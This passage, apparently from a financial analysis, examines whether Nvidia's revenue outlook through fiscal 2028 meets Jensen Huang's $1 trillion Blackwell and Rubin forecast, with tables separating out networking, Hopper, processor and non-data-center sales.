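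The investigations continue, and only the export-control issues could affect deliveries. A committee of independent directors is investigating reports that Huang was the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Congress is examining those reports and the suspected diversion of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The board has formed a separate committee on national security and export controls, and Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer. Stricter checks on buyers could delay some overseas sales, but this would probably cost Nvidia little while systems are scarce.

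On 1 December, at a UBS conference, Kress reaffirmed growth of about 75%. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everything is completely still intact". She spoke two weeks after the new export rule and said that demand still exceeded supply despite it. Nvidia had not yet filed its full quarterly report, which it normally publishes with its results and which gives more detail on customers and commitments. Kress said the report was nearly complete.

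### Three years of total revenue

Nvidia's three fiscal years closely match the period of Huang's forecast. Expectations for their combined revenue have risen by about $316 billion since March:

| Source and date | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, March 2026 | $216 billion | $369 billion | $480 billion | $1.07 trillion |
| Analysts, before the August results | $216 billion | $396 billion | $570 billion | $1.18 trillion |
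| Nvidia, August 2026 | $216 billion | $409 billion | $695 billion | $1.32 trillion |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | $216 billion | $424 billion | $741 billion | $1.38 trillion |

More than four-fifths of the increase is in fiscal 2028, the only one of the three years that has not begun. The first two years are now fairly certain. Even if revenue in the January quarter were at the bottom of Nvidia's range, the fiscal 2027 total would be only $4 billion lower.

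The $1.38 trillion can't be compared directly with Huang's $1 trillion, because it includes products that he left out.

### Subtracting what the forecast excludes

The table subtracts those products from revenue. Sales outside data centers, mostly gaming chips and workstations, are an assumed 7% of revenue throughout. For Hopper, the table subtracts Joseph Moore's estimate of $25 billion in 2025 and an assumed $5 billion in fiscal 2027. Nvidia sold about $3 billion to China in the July and October quarters of that fiscal year.

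Stand-alone processors are the other excluded product with a published figure. In May, Kress expected nearly $20 billion in processor sales for the year. In November, Nvidia expected processor revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, which means at least $40 billion. The last subtraction assumes that networking stays at 20% of data center revenue, its share in the April quarter.

| $ billion | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Three years |
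|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 216 | 424 | 741 | 1,381 |
| Sales outside data centers | −22 | −31 | −52 | −105 |
| Hopper | −25 | −5 | 0 | −30 |
| Stand-alone processors | 0 | −20 | −40 | −60 |
| **Blackwell and Rubin, with networking** | **169** | **368** | **649** | **1,186** |
| Networking | −31 | −79 | −138 | −248 |
| **Blackwell and Rubin, without networking** | **138** | **289** | **511** | **938** |

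Nvidia's outlook exceeds $1 trillion by $186 billion if the forecast includes networking, but falls $62 billion short if it doesn't. The shortfall would shrink to about $20 billion if networking's share were 16%, as it was in fiscal 2026.

The difference between fiscal and calendar years matters more than it did in March, because Nvidia now expects to be selling much more by January 2028. At the pace in the quarterly table above, the 30 days of that month that count toward fiscal 2028 would bring in about $70 billion of data center revenue. The days of January 2025 that the fiscal years leave out are worth about $11 billion. Using calendar years would lower the total with networking by about $60 billion, to $1.13 trillion. The total without networking would fall to about $890 billion.

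Excluding Rubin Ultra, as Huang did in March, could remove most of the remaining margin over the forecast. Nvidia plans to launch it in 2027. If it begins shipping in the quarter to October 2027 and makes up 18% of data center revenue, as Vera Rubin did in its first quarter, and then half of revenue in November and December, it would bring in about $107 billion by the end of the year. Without those sales, the calendar total would be roughly $1.02 trillion, just above the forecast.

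Nvidia has published no sales figures for Groq-based systems, so the table does not subtract them. Subtracting them could turn that narrow margin into a small shortfall, as could subtracting networking equipment that customers buy separately from the racks. But Nvidia may well report Rubin Ultra as Rubin, which would make the margin comfortable again.

The November outlook also helps settle whether Huang meant to include networking. If he did not, his $1 trillion would exclude another $190 billion to $250 billion of networking sales. Adding those, Hopper, stand-alone processors and sales outside data centers would bring total revenue to between $1.39 trillion and $1.44 trillion. Because Huang called the $1 trillion a minimum, he would have been forecasting at least that much revenue in March, which is more than Nvidia expected in November, even after three strong quarters and two unusually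 optimistic outlooks. That is hard to believe, so the forecast very probably includes networking, at least when Nvidia sells it with its systems.

### How much Nvidia has already sold

Nvidia's data center revenue was $465 billion from the start of fiscal 2026 to 25 October 2026. Excluding Hopper, it was about $437 billion, or 44% of the $1 trillion, although a small part of that came from stand-alone processors. If networking doesn't count toward the forecast, the figure is about $350 billion.

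By then, 60% of the three-year period had passed. Sales were behind an even pace, as expected for a company growing this fast. If the January quarter matches Nvidia's guidance, total sales including networking will reach $537 billion by the end of that month, slightly more than half of the $1 trillion, with eleven months left.

Sales still have to grow somewhat to reach the $1 trillion forecast. If data center sales other than Hopper stayed at their October pace until the end of 2027, the total would be about $940 billion.

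But the growth it needs is much lower than it was. In March, analysts' estimates implied that data center sales would have to rise 39% in 2027 for the total to reach $1 trillion. On the same simple method, which counts all data center revenue, they would now have to rise only 5%. Removing Hopper and stand-alone processors raises the requirement to 26%, because both the earlier sales and the base for measuring growth are then smaller:

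| | Sales needed in fiscal 2028 | Rise from fiscal 2027 | Rise implied by Nvidia's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| With networking | $463 billion | 26% | 76% |
| Without networking | $573 billion | 98% | 77% |

With networking included, Nvidia would reach $1 trillion if its sales averaged about $116 billion a quarter in fiscal 2028, roughly 10% more than it sold in the October quarter. It could reach that total even if growth fell well short of its 75% outlook. At the 44% growth that analysts expected before August, the three-year total would be $1.06 trillion.
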